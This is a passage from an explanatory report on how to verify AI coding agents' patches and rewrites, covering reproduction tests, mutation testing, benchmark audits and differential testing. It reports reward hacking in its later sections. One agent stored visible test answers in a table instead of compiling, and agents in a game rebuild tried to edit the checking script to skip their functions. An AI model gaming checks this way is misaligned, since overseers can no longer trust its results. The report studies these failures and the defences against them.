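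Guo and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, on 50 bugs from SWE-bench Pro, to find out which mattered. The full system solved 56% of the bugs, the version without diagnosis 48%, and plain mini-SWE-agent 44%. Diagnosis helped only when the generated tests were wrong, raising the success rate in those cases from 40.6% to 53.1%. That makes sense, since a test with a wrong expected value still runs the faulty code, and an agent can learn from watching it run. But the rise amounts to only four bugs, so it is uncertain how much each part contributed.

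### Valid reproductions that judge patches wrongly

The Django test was a proper fail-to-pass test, but it still accepted a wrong patch. A test can also reject a correct patch that works differently from what the test's author expected. In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error, using 619 tasks in ten programming languages and 82,579 patches that coding agents had written for those tasks. Of these patches, 27,749 pass the official tests for their task and count as correct, and the other 54,830 fail and count as incorrect.

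An agent writes a set of tests for each issue, and the benchmark runs those tests on the old code, on the human developer's fix (the reference fix) and on every patch. The tests succeed under the benchmark's joint measure only if they do all of the following:

- fail on the old code and pass on the reference fix
- pass on every correct patch
- fail on every incorrect patch.

In an invented example, the date parser has four candidate patches. Patches A and B follow the calendar correctly. For an impossible date, A reports "invalid date", as the reference fix does, while B reports "no such day". The bug report doesn't specify the wording. Patch C treats every year as a leap year, and patch D treats every fourth year as one, wrongly including 2100.

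| What the tests require | Fail before and pass after the reference fix? | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | D (wrong) | Joint success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept 29 February 2024 | Yes | Accept | Accept | **Accept** | **Accept** | No |
| Also reject 29 February 2023 | Yes | Accept | Accept | Reject | **Accept** | No |
| Also reject 29 February 2100, with the words "invalid date" | Yes | Accept | **Reject** | Reject | Reject | No |
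| The same, with any error message | Yes | Accept | Accept | Reject | Reject | Yes |

Bold marks a wrong verdict. All four sets of tests reproduce the fault, but only the last gives the right verdict on every patch. If these were the results on four separate tasks, the reproduction rate would be 100%. On average, the tests would accept 87.5% of correct patches and reject 62.5% of wrong ones, and the joint rate would be 25%.

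On the real benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest joint rate, 9.21% (95% interval 6.95 to 11.47). Its tests failed before the reference fix and passed after it on 59.29% of tasks. Claude Opus 5's tests did so more often, on 68.17% of tasks, but its joint rate was lower, at 7.11%.

These joint rates understate how good the tests are. Each task has an average of about 45 correct patches and 89 incorrect ones, and a test fails if it misjudges even one. Lu and colleagues also removed tasks that agents could easily reproduce. And the official tests, which decide which patches count as correct, aren't perfect. In one task, about the Caddy web server, GPT-5.6 Sol's test didn't check the order of a list of addresses, but the official tests did, even though the bug report didn't mention order.

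The average rates are more useful to someone deciding whether to trust a test. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 89% of incorrect patches but accepted only 50% of correct ones. If half of the patches under consideration are correct, a patch that passes one of these tests has roughly an 80% chance of being correct. A failure is weaker evidence that a patch is wrong, because the tests also reject half of the correct patches.

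That estimate applies to patches from elsewhere and is probably too high when an agent keeps editing its own patch until its own test passes, because the agent can satisfy the test without fixing the fault. Ceka and colleagues measured this in older agents. With SWE-agent, which lets the model choose its own steps, 17–26% of patches passed the agent's reproduction test but failed the official tests. The figure was 4–5% for Agentless, which follows a fixed procedure.

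A test that rejects correct patches can also do damage, since an agent with a good fix may rework it to pass the test. The Caddy test required an error when a certain setting was empty, although neither the bug report nor the official tests required one. The prompt in *ExecCritic* (2026) is meant to prevent such tests. It allows a test to require an exact value or message only if the bug report, the documentation or an existing public test specifies it. Otherwise, the test should check the weakest property that the bug report guarantees and the old code violates.

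Learning to write good tests seems to make a model better at repair. Lu and colleagues trained one copy of a small open model on examples of repair, and another on the same examples plus examples of test writing, chosen for how well the tests judged patches. The second copy solved 71.8% of SWE-bench Verified per attempt, compared with 67.5% for the first, and also did better on two other benchmarks. It had about three times as much training data, which may explain some of the gain. The result is a reason to train models on testing, but it doesn't show that a trained agent needs a rule to reproduce the bug first.

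### Issues that someone has already fixed

Agents also receive reports of bugs that no longer exist, because another change has fixed them or the report is a duplicate. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) built FixedBench, a benchmark of such cases. For each of 200 issues from SWE-bench Verified, they applied the human developer's fix to the code and then gave an agent the original issue. The right response was to leave the program alone, though the agent could add tests or comments.

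In tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, the five models edited the program anyway in 35–65% of cases. The researchers then varied the instructions for two of the models. The table gives the share of cases in which each model correctly left the program alone.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The issue alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the issue | 56.5% | 36.5% |
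| Reproduce the issue, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the issue, then fix it or, if it isn't there, report that and change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Telling the agents to reproduce the issue first made no difference to Sonnet and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. The agents needed explicit permission to leave the code unchanged. Gloaguen and colleagues used another model to label Sonnet's logs and found that Sonnet identified the fault as already fixed in 79.5% of runs under the plain reproduction instruction and 81.0% of runs with permission to abstain. Without that permission, it frequently edited the code anyway. The plain instruction was to reproduce the issue and then fix it, which implies that there is something to fix.

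Allowing the models to abstain didn't reduce either one's success on bugs that were still present. Other changes helped less. When the repository already contained a correct test for the fixed issue, Sonnet left the program alone in 72.7% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 70.0%. Giving GPT-5.4 mini more time to think had no significant effect.

Permission to abstain can make agents more likely to leave a partly fixed fault alone. For each of 150 issues, Gloaguen and colleagues applied an incorrect patch from a weaker model, then asked agents to resolve the issue. Sonnet wrongly left the code unchanged in 70.7% of cases when given only the issue and in 81.3% when also given permission to abstain. GPT-5.4 mini did so in 77.3% and 93.6% of cases, respectively.

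The likely reason is that a partial fix often handles the example in the report. An agent tries that example, sees the right result, concludes that the fault has gone and stops, as instructed. With the Django fault, an agent that tried only the repaired form would make this mistake.

Few correct fixes were lost this way, because the agents rarely repaired partly fixed code under either instruction. Sonnet solved 8.7% of these issues when given the issue alone and 6.0% when allowed to abstain, while GPT-5.4 mini solved 5.3% and 2.9%. The greater danger may be that an agent reports a bug that still exists as resolved and a maintainer closes the issue. Gloaguen and colleagues leave this problem unsolved, but asking the agent to test every behaviour in the report before it abstains, and to list what it tried, might reduce the risk.

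### What the test tells a reviewer

Google engineers who have more confidence in an agent's patch when it includes a reproduction test don't always expect the same of patches written by people. Cheng and colleagues found that in 2024, only 39% of human-written fixes for one common kind of crash at Google included a change to the tests.

The reviewers' confidence is partly justified. When the agent chose its own order, 18% of all its patches contained a plausible fix, compared with 24% of patches that included any test and 44% of those whose test failed on the old code and passed on the agent's fix. Under the test-first instruction, patches with a test were about as likely to contain a plausible fix as patches overall (16% against 17%), but the figure was 48% for those whose test failed and then passed. Part of the reason may be that easy bugs are easier both to test and to fix, so these figures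 don't establish that tests cause better fixes. A reviewer can still use a test that fails and then passes as a sign that a patch is more likely to be right.

Even so, more than half of the patches with such a test were wrong. The agent sometimes shaped the fix to suit its own test, or the test to suit its fix, so a reviewer who sees the test pass may be overconfident. Cheng and colleagues didn't measure whether reviewers make better decisions when a patch includes a test.

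The most common failure was leaving the test out of the patch, usually because the agent had written one and deleted it before finishing. In 77% of those deletions the agent had treated the test as temporary, and in the rest it couldn't get a broken test to work. Google's system made the problem worse because it generates several patches for a bug and picks the most common version. Tests vary more than fixes do, so patches with the same fix but different tests were counted separately and were less likely to be picked. Grouping patches by the fix alone, and preferring a version with a test within each group, raised the share of selected patches that had both a plausible fix and a valid test from 8% to 16%.

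### Three possible benefits

Requiring agents to reproduce a fault before fixing it could lead to more correct fixes, fewer needless edits or better evidence for reviewers. Each of these benefits calls for a different rule.

The evidence that reproducing a fault first leads to more correct fixes is weak. Many agents already try to reproduce faults without being required to, so requiring it may change little. The larger gains came from systems that did more than reproduce the fault, such as testing several behaviours and examining the running program. Most of the models tested are also well behind current ones, and nobody has shown how much a simple requirement to reproduce first helps the best agents on hard faults.

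To avoid needless edits, an agent has to run the program before changing it. A rule requiring this also has to say that "no change needed" is an acceptable result, because FixedBench gives no reason to expect an improvement otherwise.

Whether the agent writes the test before or after the fix makes little difference to reviewers. Among patches with a test that failed on the old code and passed on the new code, 48% had plausible fixes when the agent wrote the test first and 43% when it wrote the test last. CI can run the new test on the old code in either case. Maintainers who mainly want evidence can therefore require a test that fails before the change and passes after it, and let the agent decide when to write it.

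## What passing tests do and do not show

Once a fix passes its reproduction test, CI runs the rest of the suite. A run with no failures is evidence only about the inputs and properties that the tests check.

Even a large suite can omit a whole kind of input. Under human supervision, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler that passes a widely used compiler test suite of more than 900 C programs. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) ran the compiler on 299 other tests, and it passed 83.3%. Almost all the failures involved invalid programs, which a compiler should reject. For example, it accepted a call that passed three numbers to a function taking two. The original suite checks only that valid programs run correctly, so it could not have shown that the compiler accepts invalid ones.

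Other gaps in test coverage are narrower. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a fix to a Django function that escapes special characters in web pages. The developers' tests check that function's output but not the code that processes web addresses afterwards, so a patch that omits a necessary change to that code still passes every test.

### Coverage and mutation testing

Teams often judge a test suite by its line coverage, the share of the program's lines that run during the tests. Low coverage is a clear warning, since a test can't find a fault in a line that never runs. High coverage is only limited evidence that the tests would catch faults, because a line counts as covered even if no test checks its result.

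Here is how a date parser might decide whether a year is a leap year:

1. If the year is divisible by 400, answer yes.
2. Otherwise, if it is divisible by 100, answer no.
3. Otherwise, answer yes if it is divisible by 4 and no if it isn't.

Running this code on 2000, 2100 and 2024 gives 100% line coverage, even if the tests never look at the answers.

Mutation testing measures whether a suite can detect faults. A tool plants one small fault at a time in a copy of the program and runs the suite on each faulty copy, called a mutant. If any test fails, the suite has caught the fault. The mutation score is the share of planted faults that the suite catches. The table shows five planted faults and a suite that checks that 2000 and 2024 are leap years and that 2023 and 2100 are not.

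| Planted fault | Test that fails | Caught? |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 uses 100 instead of 400 | 2100 | Yes |
| Step 2 is missing | 2100 | Yes |
| Step 3 always answers yes | 2023 | Yes |
| Step 3 uses 2 instead of 4 | None | No |
| Step 2 uses 25 instead of 100 | None | No |

The score is three out of five, or 60%, although coverage is 100%. When step 3 uses 2, the program treats 2026 as a leap year, and no test in the suite catches this. Adding a test for 2026 raises the score to 80%. No test can catch the last fault, because it never changes the answer. A year divisible by both 25 and 4 is also divisible by 100, and a year that isn't divisible by 4 isn't a leap year anyway. Testers call this an equivalent mutant and leave it out of the count, so the final score is four out of four.

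Even a perfect score depends on which faults the tool inserted. If step 1 used 200 instead of 400, all five tests would pass, but the program would wrongly treat 2200 as a leap year.

Researchers now use the same idea to strengthen benchmarks. *SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes code that the tests never run from code that they run without properly checking the result. To find the unchecked behaviour, its system writes plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then writes new tests to reject them.

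A mutation score also doesn't show whether a suite rejects correct programs. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) therefore recommends reporting both the share of faulty programs that a suite detects and the share of correct programs that it rejects.

### How often passing patches are wrong

Most estimates of how often wrong patches pass the tests come from SWE-bench and its subsets. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two early ones. In a manual analysis of 251 patches from an agent running on GPT-4, 12.75% were wrong but passed the tests. Across three systems on SWE-bench Verified, 7.8% of the patches that passed were wrong.

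*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests and ran them on both the agents' patches and the human developers' fixes. When a patch and a fix behaved differently, two of the researchers read the code to decide whether the original tests were too weak. In one task, a function in the plotting library seaborn had to handle missing values in two columns of data. An agent's patch passed the original test, in which both columns had missing values, but crashed when only one column did.

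Yu and colleagues found 36 tasks with insufficient tests, 26 of them in SWE-bench Verified and 23 in SWE-bench Lite (some tasks are in both). On those tasks, 15.7% of the 584 passing patches in Verified were wrong, as were 28.4% of the 599 in Lite. In total, they found 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had marked as passing, including some that passed because it misread the test results. The percentages cover only tasks with weak tests, so they don't give the error rate for the whole benchmark. The agents tested are also now old.

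Newer audits give higher figures. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the strengthened tests from SWE-ABS rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about 20%. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an AI auditor tried to write, for each passing patch, a test that the patch would fail and the human fix would pass. It succeeded for 26.8% of the patches.

Some of those patches may be acceptable, because a patch can differ harmlessly from the human fix. Before its main count, SWE-ABS revised or removed new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because they were tied to quirks of the human fix. The share of passing patches on this benchmark that are wrong is therefore probably between 8% and 27%.

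OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, partly because its tests often reject correct patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious problems with the tests or description in 59.4% of the tasks. In one task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a working solution that gives the function another name fails.

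The other reason was that the models' training data included some of the answers. Every model that OpenAI checked could reproduce either the human-written fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. A model may therefore pass by reproducing a fix from its training data.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken. Over eight months, the best models' pass rate on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. If the 30% estimate and the 80.3% pass rate are both right, the best model passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Tests that check too little may explain many of these passes. Engineers judged such tests to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and OpenAI's agent-assisted review did so in 4.1%.

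### What maintainers reject

Tests also can't show whether a project should accept a patch. METR found that maintainers would refuse about half of the agents' passing patches. Fussiness could partly explain this, so METR also tried a lower standard, counting a patch as acceptable if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being ready to merge. About 85% of the human patches met roughly that standard. The agents' scores, measured relative to the human patches, were still about half what the tests suggested.

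Maintainers said they refused patches mainly because the patches didn't fix the problem, broke other code, or were poorly written. The mix of reasons changed as models improved. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many patches went from failing the tests to passing them with poor code, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality. METR told maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favored the agents, but maintainers also had no CI results to help them judge, which put the agents at a disadvantage.

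METR found little sign that the tests rejected good patches. Maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one. This sample is small, and OpenAI had chosen tasks that a strong model kept failing, which are more likely to have faulty tests.

Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* presents a benchmark built around the maintainer's decision. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, hidden tests and a maintainer's written marking scheme determine the result. The scheme includes whether the patch stays within its task and follows the project's conventions. AI Beat (2026) reports that the benchmark also runs the agent's own tests on broken code to see whether they fail, a small-scale form of mutation testing.

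### Tests by the model that wrote the code

When a model writes both the code and the tests, the tests may share the code's mistakes.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured this with five models on three sets of Python problems. Each model attempted every problem ten times. The researchers kept solutions that ran and gave some wrong answers but failed no more than half of the reference tests. For each problem, they used the one that was hardest to detect. They then asked the model to write tests under different conditions. A test suite detected the fault if at least one of its tests failed on the wrong solution and passed on a correct one.

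Tests that a model wrote in a fresh session, from the problem description alone, detected about 25% of the faults. When the model wrote the tests in the same conversation as the code, they detected about 14%. Showing the code to a model in a fresh session reduced detection by a similar amount.

| Model | Points lost when the model saw the code in a fresh session | Points lost in the same conversation |
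|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 15.2 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 18.2 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 12.9 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 7.9 |

When a model could see the code, it seemed not to use the description. Tests based on both detected only 1.9 percentage points more faults than tests based on the code alone. Asking the model to summarise the code, reason step by step or verify its tests didn't close the gap. On one set of problems, even deliberately vague descriptions without the code produced better tests than a full description with it.

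Line coverage was above 95% under nearly every condition, whether or not the tests found the faults, so it would not have revealed the difference. The number of tests was also a poor guide. Claude Haiku wrote 7,789 tests when it saw the code and had to verify its work, and 4,374 when it saw only the description, but the smaller set found more faults. Most likely, models that had seen the code wrote tests that expected the wrong answers. Tests written from the description detected more of the faulty behaviour, even though they often exercised it less.

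The problems were short and self-contained, and most of the models were small or cheap, so stronger models on real projects may do better. Konstantinou and colleagues also didn't try having a different model write the tests. Even the tests written without the code missed three-quarters of these hard-to-detect faults.

At Google, whether an agent wrote its test before or after the fix made almost no difference to the number of bugs it fixed. That finding doesn't conflict with this result, which is about whether tests detect a wrong solution. A project can apply this result by giving the bug report or specification to a fresh session and asking it for tests, without showing it the diff.

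A test with a wrong expected value can do lasting harm. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out that such a test passes on the faulty code and covers it, so a project that judges new tests by passing and coverage will favour it. If somebody later corrects the code, the test will fail, and an agent may respond by restoring the fault. The review *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) warns that an expected value based only on a model's knowledge can be wrong with no sign of error. Taking the value from a published calendar, the documentation or a user's report avoids this.

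### Passing the tests without doing the task

An agent told to make the tests pass can delete a failing test, skip it or change its expected value. It can also add code that checks for the test's input and returns a stored answer. AI researchers call this reward hacking.

Zhao and colleagues gave agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not a second set of tests that combined those features as the written specification required. Most agents passed nearly all the visible tests. On the C compiler task, one agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table and submitted a program that looked up the answers instead of compiling the code. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run was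 a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the system kept whichever attempt scored higher on the visible tests.

Such deliberate cheating was rare. More often, agents built features that worked separately but failed together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, partly because its code for grouping rows couldn't find columns from a second table. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking too, though it looks more like unfinished work. The visible tests didn't detect either problem. The largest gap between visible and hidden results was 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

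More recent models still game tests. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a trial on coding problems that were impossible to solve honestly. The model gamed the tests on more than a third of the problems. Instructing it not to lowered the rate to a fifth, so an instruction helps but isn't enough. Both rates were lower than Claude Opus 4.6's.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain found that one recent Claude model had looked up the existing fix in most of its successes on SWE-bench Pro. Its scores dropped sharply when it couldn't reach the project's history or much of the internet. Reusing an existing fix is sensible in ordinary work, so this is more of a problem for benchmarks than for maintainers.

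A project can keep some tests where the agent can't read them and run them only when a change is ready to land. This is the main defence against code that passes tests by storing the expected answers. If the agent receives a detailed report of each failure and tries again, it will gradually learn what the hidden tests contain, so the report should be brief. Hiding tests is harder for open-source projects, because their tests are usually public.

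Showing the agent more tests isn't a reliable substitute. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on one database task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler.

**Protected test files.** CI can restore the existing tests from the main branch before it runs them, so an agent's edits to them don't affect the result. The settings that select which tests run need the same protection. Some legitimate changes require edits to tests, for instance when a feature changes the correct result or when code is deleted along with its tests. A person should approve those edits separately.

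Deleted and skipped tests don't fail, so a report of "no failures" looks the same with or without them. CI can compare the names and number of tests that ran with those on the main branch and block the change if any are missing. Results can also go missing by accident. Yu and colleagues found that SWE-bench's log parser misread some test names when the output ran over two lines. This and similar defects caused errors in more than half of the tasks in both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite. With a corrected parser, they found 79 wrong patches in Verified that had counted as passing.

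### Requirements that resist testing

Better tests are largely the answer when somebody can state exactly what the code should do. In *SWE-Proof*, some agents first wrote a formal specification, which states the required behaviour precisely enough for a computer to check a proof against it. Under the auditor's new tests, their average pass rate fell by only 0.1 percentage points, compared with 27.0 points for agents that wrote the specification in structured English. But a proof covers only what the specification includes. Stricter tests can also reject correct patches. In the study by Lu and colleagues, the model whose tests rejected the most wrong patches also rejected half of the correct ones.

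It is harder to test whether a change suits the design of the existing code. *Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues) tested 23 combinations of model and tools on 21 C++ tasks. In 64 of the 483 results (13%), the program behaved correctly but the code had the wrong structure. Automatic checks of structure detected this, so a project can test some design rules. For example, a check could require every part of a calendar program to use the same table of month lengths. But somebody has to foresee a shortcut to write a check for it, and an agent may take a different shortcut.

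Readability is even harder to check automatically. A tool can check indentation and line length, but it can't reliably tell whether a function's name will mislead the next reader. A misleading name doesn't change how the program runs, so no test of behaviour will fail, but someone may later rely on the name and make a mistake.

Tests can't correct a wrong guess about what the user wants. If a user asks for a date parser to accept "03/04/2024", an American probably means 4 March and a Briton 3 April, so somebody has to ask the user which date they mean.

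## Checking that a rewrite behaves like the old system

A rewrite involves less guessing about what users want, because they already have a program that does it. A developer can run the old date parser to find out whether "03/04/2024" means March or April. The old version serves as the oracle, and its results can't repeat the mistakes of the model that wrote the new code, as an agent's own tests can.

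Before comparing the two versions, a team has to decide how alike they need to be.

### Grades of sameness

The strictest standard is that the new source code compiles to exactly the same bytes of machine code as the old program. Both then do the same thing on every input, provided they run in the same environment. Meeting this standard normally requires the original language and compiler, so it is no use for moving a program from Python to Rust. It suits people who want to recover source code they don't have, such as fans rebuilding old video games.

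Requiring identical outputs on a set of inputs is a weaker standard, but it works across programming languages. Its strength depends on the inputs and on what the team counts as output. For example, if a program writes a log file that another program reads, comparing only the screen output will miss changes to the log.

A conformance suite is a collection of tests for a published standard, such as test262 for JavaScript. Two programs that pass and fail the same tests can still differ wherever the standard leaves a choice, such as the wording of error messages. They can also give different wrong answers on a test that both fail.

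The last standard is that the rewrite must match the old system in whatever users rely on. This permits changes that nobody will notice, but it also covers properties that can't be checked by comparing outputs, such as speed. Vagabond Research's *Your LLM Doesn't Write Correct Code. It Writes Plausible Code* describes a 576,000-line Rust reimplementation of the database SQLite, written by a language model. The reimplementation passed all its tests and used SQLite's file format correctly, but in a benchmark that looked up rows by key in a 100-row table, it took 1,815 milliseconds, compared with 0.09 milliseconds for SQLite.

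The choice between a conformance suite and a comparison of old and new outputs matters most when users depend on a bug. Suppose the old date parser turns the impossible date 31 April into 1 May, and one customer's accounting software writes "31" for the last day of every month. A rewrite that rejects 31 April will do better on a conformance suite but break that customer's imports. Comparing the outputs of the two systems would flag the change before release. The team may still fix the bug, but it can do so later and warn the customer first.

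### Rebuilding a game from its machine code

Maurice Heumann used coding agents to reconstruct the source code of Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2, a 2009 shooter. According to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*, the first month's code was easy to read but wrong. The agents had got data types wrong, invented some logic and left other logic out. Trying to fix this code took longer than starting again would have.

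Heumann then switched to the compiler that the game's developers had used and wrote a script to compare each rebuilt function with the original, byte by byte. Functions and data sit at different addresses in the two programs, so the script skips the address bytes in calls and data references and checks that they lead to the same targets. Each function either passes or fails, and one that passes has even the original's bugs.

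The agents immediately tried to cheat. Some pasted machine instructions into the C++ source, which produces the right bytes without recovering any source code. They also repeatedly tried to edit the script so it would skip their functions. Heumann banned the pasted instructions, and CI now compares a fingerprint of the script with one stored where the agents can't change it.

With the check in place, cheaper models that had earlier produced very bad results became useful. After almost two more months, 99% of the game's functions were present and 83% matched. Heumann believes the other 16% behave correctly and reports that the game runs flawlessly. The evidence for those functions is mainly that the game works when people play it, which is a much weaker check than matching.

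A match doesn't show that the source code is good. Willison quotes a developer who is using Claude to rebuild a Nintendo 64 game. The developer also wants the code to look like something a programmer of that era might have written, which the script can't check.

### Recording what the old version does

When a byte-for-byte match isn't possible, the simplest check is to run the old version on some inputs, save the outputs and compare the new version's outputs with them. This catches any change in the outputs for those inputs, including changes to behaviour that nobody documented or understood, but it misses all other changes. The team can still use the recordings after the old system is gone, which matters if they want to switch off the machine it runs on.

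The outputs have to be repeatable. A report that prints the current time will differ on every run, so the team must either set the clock to a fixed time or ignore that field. Ignoring it is easier, but then the comparison won't detect whether the new version prints the time in the wrong time zone.

An Anthropic guide to code migrations describes a comparison like this. Over a weekend, Mike Krieger had hundreds of agents port an internal Python tool to 165,000 lines of TypeScript. The tool had no test suite that would work on both versions, so Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote a script that ran seven realistic scenarios through each version and compared the results. Krieger treated any change in behaviour as a bug. A separate agent worked on fixing each failing scenario, and the process continued until all seven passed.

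Seven scenarios, about one for every 24,000 lines, weren't enough. Claude then designed a larger set of tests that used the whole program, and four nights in a row it ran them and fixed what broke. This turned up small annoyances that the scenarios had missed. A final check compared the output of every command with that of the Python original.

The guide also recommends checking that the comparison passes when both sides run the old code and fails when one side runs deliberately broken code. Without the second check, a script that reports perfect agreement because it is comparing two empty files could go unnoticed.

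Existing tests can do the same job as recordings if they use the program only from the outside. Tests that call internal functions may not run on the new version, because those functions may no longer exist. Bun's test suite avoided this problem because it was written in TypeScript, which was neither the old language nor the new one (Willison, 2026). *RepoMod-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents translate whole projects into another language, also tests programs only through their external interface, so the agent can organise the new code in any way. Its developers first confirm that the original program passes the tests.

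*ReCodeAgent* (2026), a system of four agents for translating repositories, translates the tests along with the program, which is riskier because the tests may then share the new code's mistakes. The paper therefore also measures how closely the translated tests match the originals. Where possible, running the original tests against the new program through a common interface avoids this problem.

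Comparing behaviour can't show that a system was actually rewritten, because the old program also passes. *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can move a whole repository to a different set of technologies, points out that an agent could return the repository unchanged and pass any fixed test suite. A new Rust program that just calls the old Python one would pass too. The check therefore also has to confirm that the old code is gone, for example by running the new version on a machine without Python.

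### Finding differences with generated inputs

People tend to record ordinary cases. Differential testing runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and compares their outputs. A generator can supply far more inputs than a person would write, including strange ones.

Suppose a company sells yearly subscriptions, and a function works out the renewal date by adding one to the year. The old version uses JavaScript's built-in dates, and an agent ports it to Rust using Chrono, a popular date library. The code looks equivalent, but if the new date doesn't exist, JavaScript rolls over into the next month, while Chrono's function for adding months returns the last day of the intended month.

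| Start date | Old renewal date | New renewal date |
|---|---|---|
| 15 June 2023 | 15 June 2024 | 15 June 2024 |
| 28 February 2024 | 28 February 2025 | 28 February 2025 |
| 29 February 2024 | **1 March 2025** | **28 February 2025** |
| 1 March 2024 | 1 March 2025 | 1 March 2025 |

The versions agree on every other date, because 29 February is the only day that can disappear when the year changes. A generator that picks dates at random from 2021 to 2024 has a 1 in 1,461 chance of picking 29 February each time. After 1,000 dates, there is a 50% chance that it has missed that day. After 10,000 dates, which take well under a second to run, the chance is about 0.1%.

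Testing boundary dates helps because many faults occur there. The generator might try the first and last day of every month, which over the same four years is only 96 dates, including 29 February 2024. The output then shows the date and the two answers, which is already a minimal reproduction.

A good generator for more complicated inputs takes some work to write. If it gives a date parser random characters, both versions will reject nearly everything, and their outputs will match even if they handle valid dates differently. It needs to produce mostly valid dates, with an occasional digit or separator changed. If the program keeps state between actions, the generator also needs to try sequences of them, because two versions of a calendar might behave the same until someone deletes an event and then undoes it.

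Differential testing can't find mistakes that both versions share, and it needs both of them running. Somebody must also decide whether each difference is a mistake in the port, a harmless variation or an old bug that the port has accidentally fixed.

STAR is a program that finds where short pieces of genetic code belong in a genome. It contains more than 20,000 lines of C and C++, and its developers no longer actively maintain it. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* reports that a team used coding agents to rewrite it in Rust, then ran both programs on 10,000 real short sequences from yeast. The team compared the location and several other fields, and the programs agreed on 99.815% of single sequences and 99.883% of paired ones.

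The two programs disagree on the remaining one or two sequences per thousand. Some of these disagreements may be harmless, because a sequence can fit equally well in two places and each program has to pick one, but a biologist would have to check them to know. The sample is also small. A fault that affected one sequence in 100,000 would have had about a 90% chance of not appearing in it, and a laboratory may process many millions of sequences.

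### Comparing both versions on live traffic

A generator produces the inputs that its author thought possible. Real users produce the inputs that matter to them, so a team can also send copies of their requests to the new version. In outline:

1. A request arrives, and the old version answers the user as usual.
2. A copy goes to the new version, whose answer no user sees.
3. A program compares the answers and records any differences.
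4. Developers or agents find the causes, correct the new version and repeat.

The team can compare the two versions on requests as they arrive, or record the requests and replay them later. Either way, the new version must not repeat a request's real effects, such as charging the customer's card a second time. It therefore needs its own copy of the database and a stand-in for the payment service, so the comparison can miss faults in how it uses the real ones. Recorded requests may contain personal data that the team has to protect.

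Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes a rewrite of the service through which customers' programs reach Claude. The service's traffic had grown about 1,800-fold since early 2024. Claude wrote a first Rust version of the main part in about a week. Showing that it matched the Python version was harder, because users of a live system often rely on quirks that the test suite doesn't cover. Anthropic therefore checked the new service against the existing one, and teams of Claude agents tracked down and fixed the differences.

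Live traffic reveals common quirks but often misses rare events. If a million requests produce no differences, the true rate is probably below three in a million, so a service that handles ten million requests a day could still give up to 30 wrong answers daily. That estimate also assumes that future requests will resemble past ones. If the subscription company compared its two versions on new subscriptions throughout June 2026, it would find no difference. The renewal dates would first differ for a customer who signed up on 29 February 2028.

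The port of the Ladybird browser's JavaScript engine was checked with both a comparison on real inputs and two large test suites. Kling (2026) explains in *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* that the port covered the part of the engine that turns a script into bytecode, the compact instructions that the rest of the engine carries out. Kling, who founded the project, gave Claude Code and Codex hundreds of small prompts to translate this part from C++ into about 25,000 lines of Rust, which took about two weeks.

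Kling required the two versions to produce identical bytecode. The rewrite caused no regressions in the 52,898 tests in test262 or the browser's own 12,461 tests. Kling also browsed the web with both versions running and compared their output for every script on the pages visited. Ladybird had made the Rust version the default on all platforms by the end of February 2026 (Ladybird, 2026).

Comparing bytecode is a better check than comparing what the scripts do. Suppose a script has a branch that runs only on 29 February. Running the script in June won't test that branch, but the bytecode still contains its instructions, so a mistake in translating them will show up as a difference. Other projects could look for a similar intermediate result to compare, such as the database query a program builds before sending it.

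The Rust code is awkward because it had to imitate the way the C++ version allocates storage in order to produce identical bytecode. Kling acknowledges that it reads like translated C++. The developers plan to simplify it when they are comfortable retiring the C++ version. They will then lose their oracle, unless they first save its output for a large collection of scripts.

### Proving that two versions are equivalent

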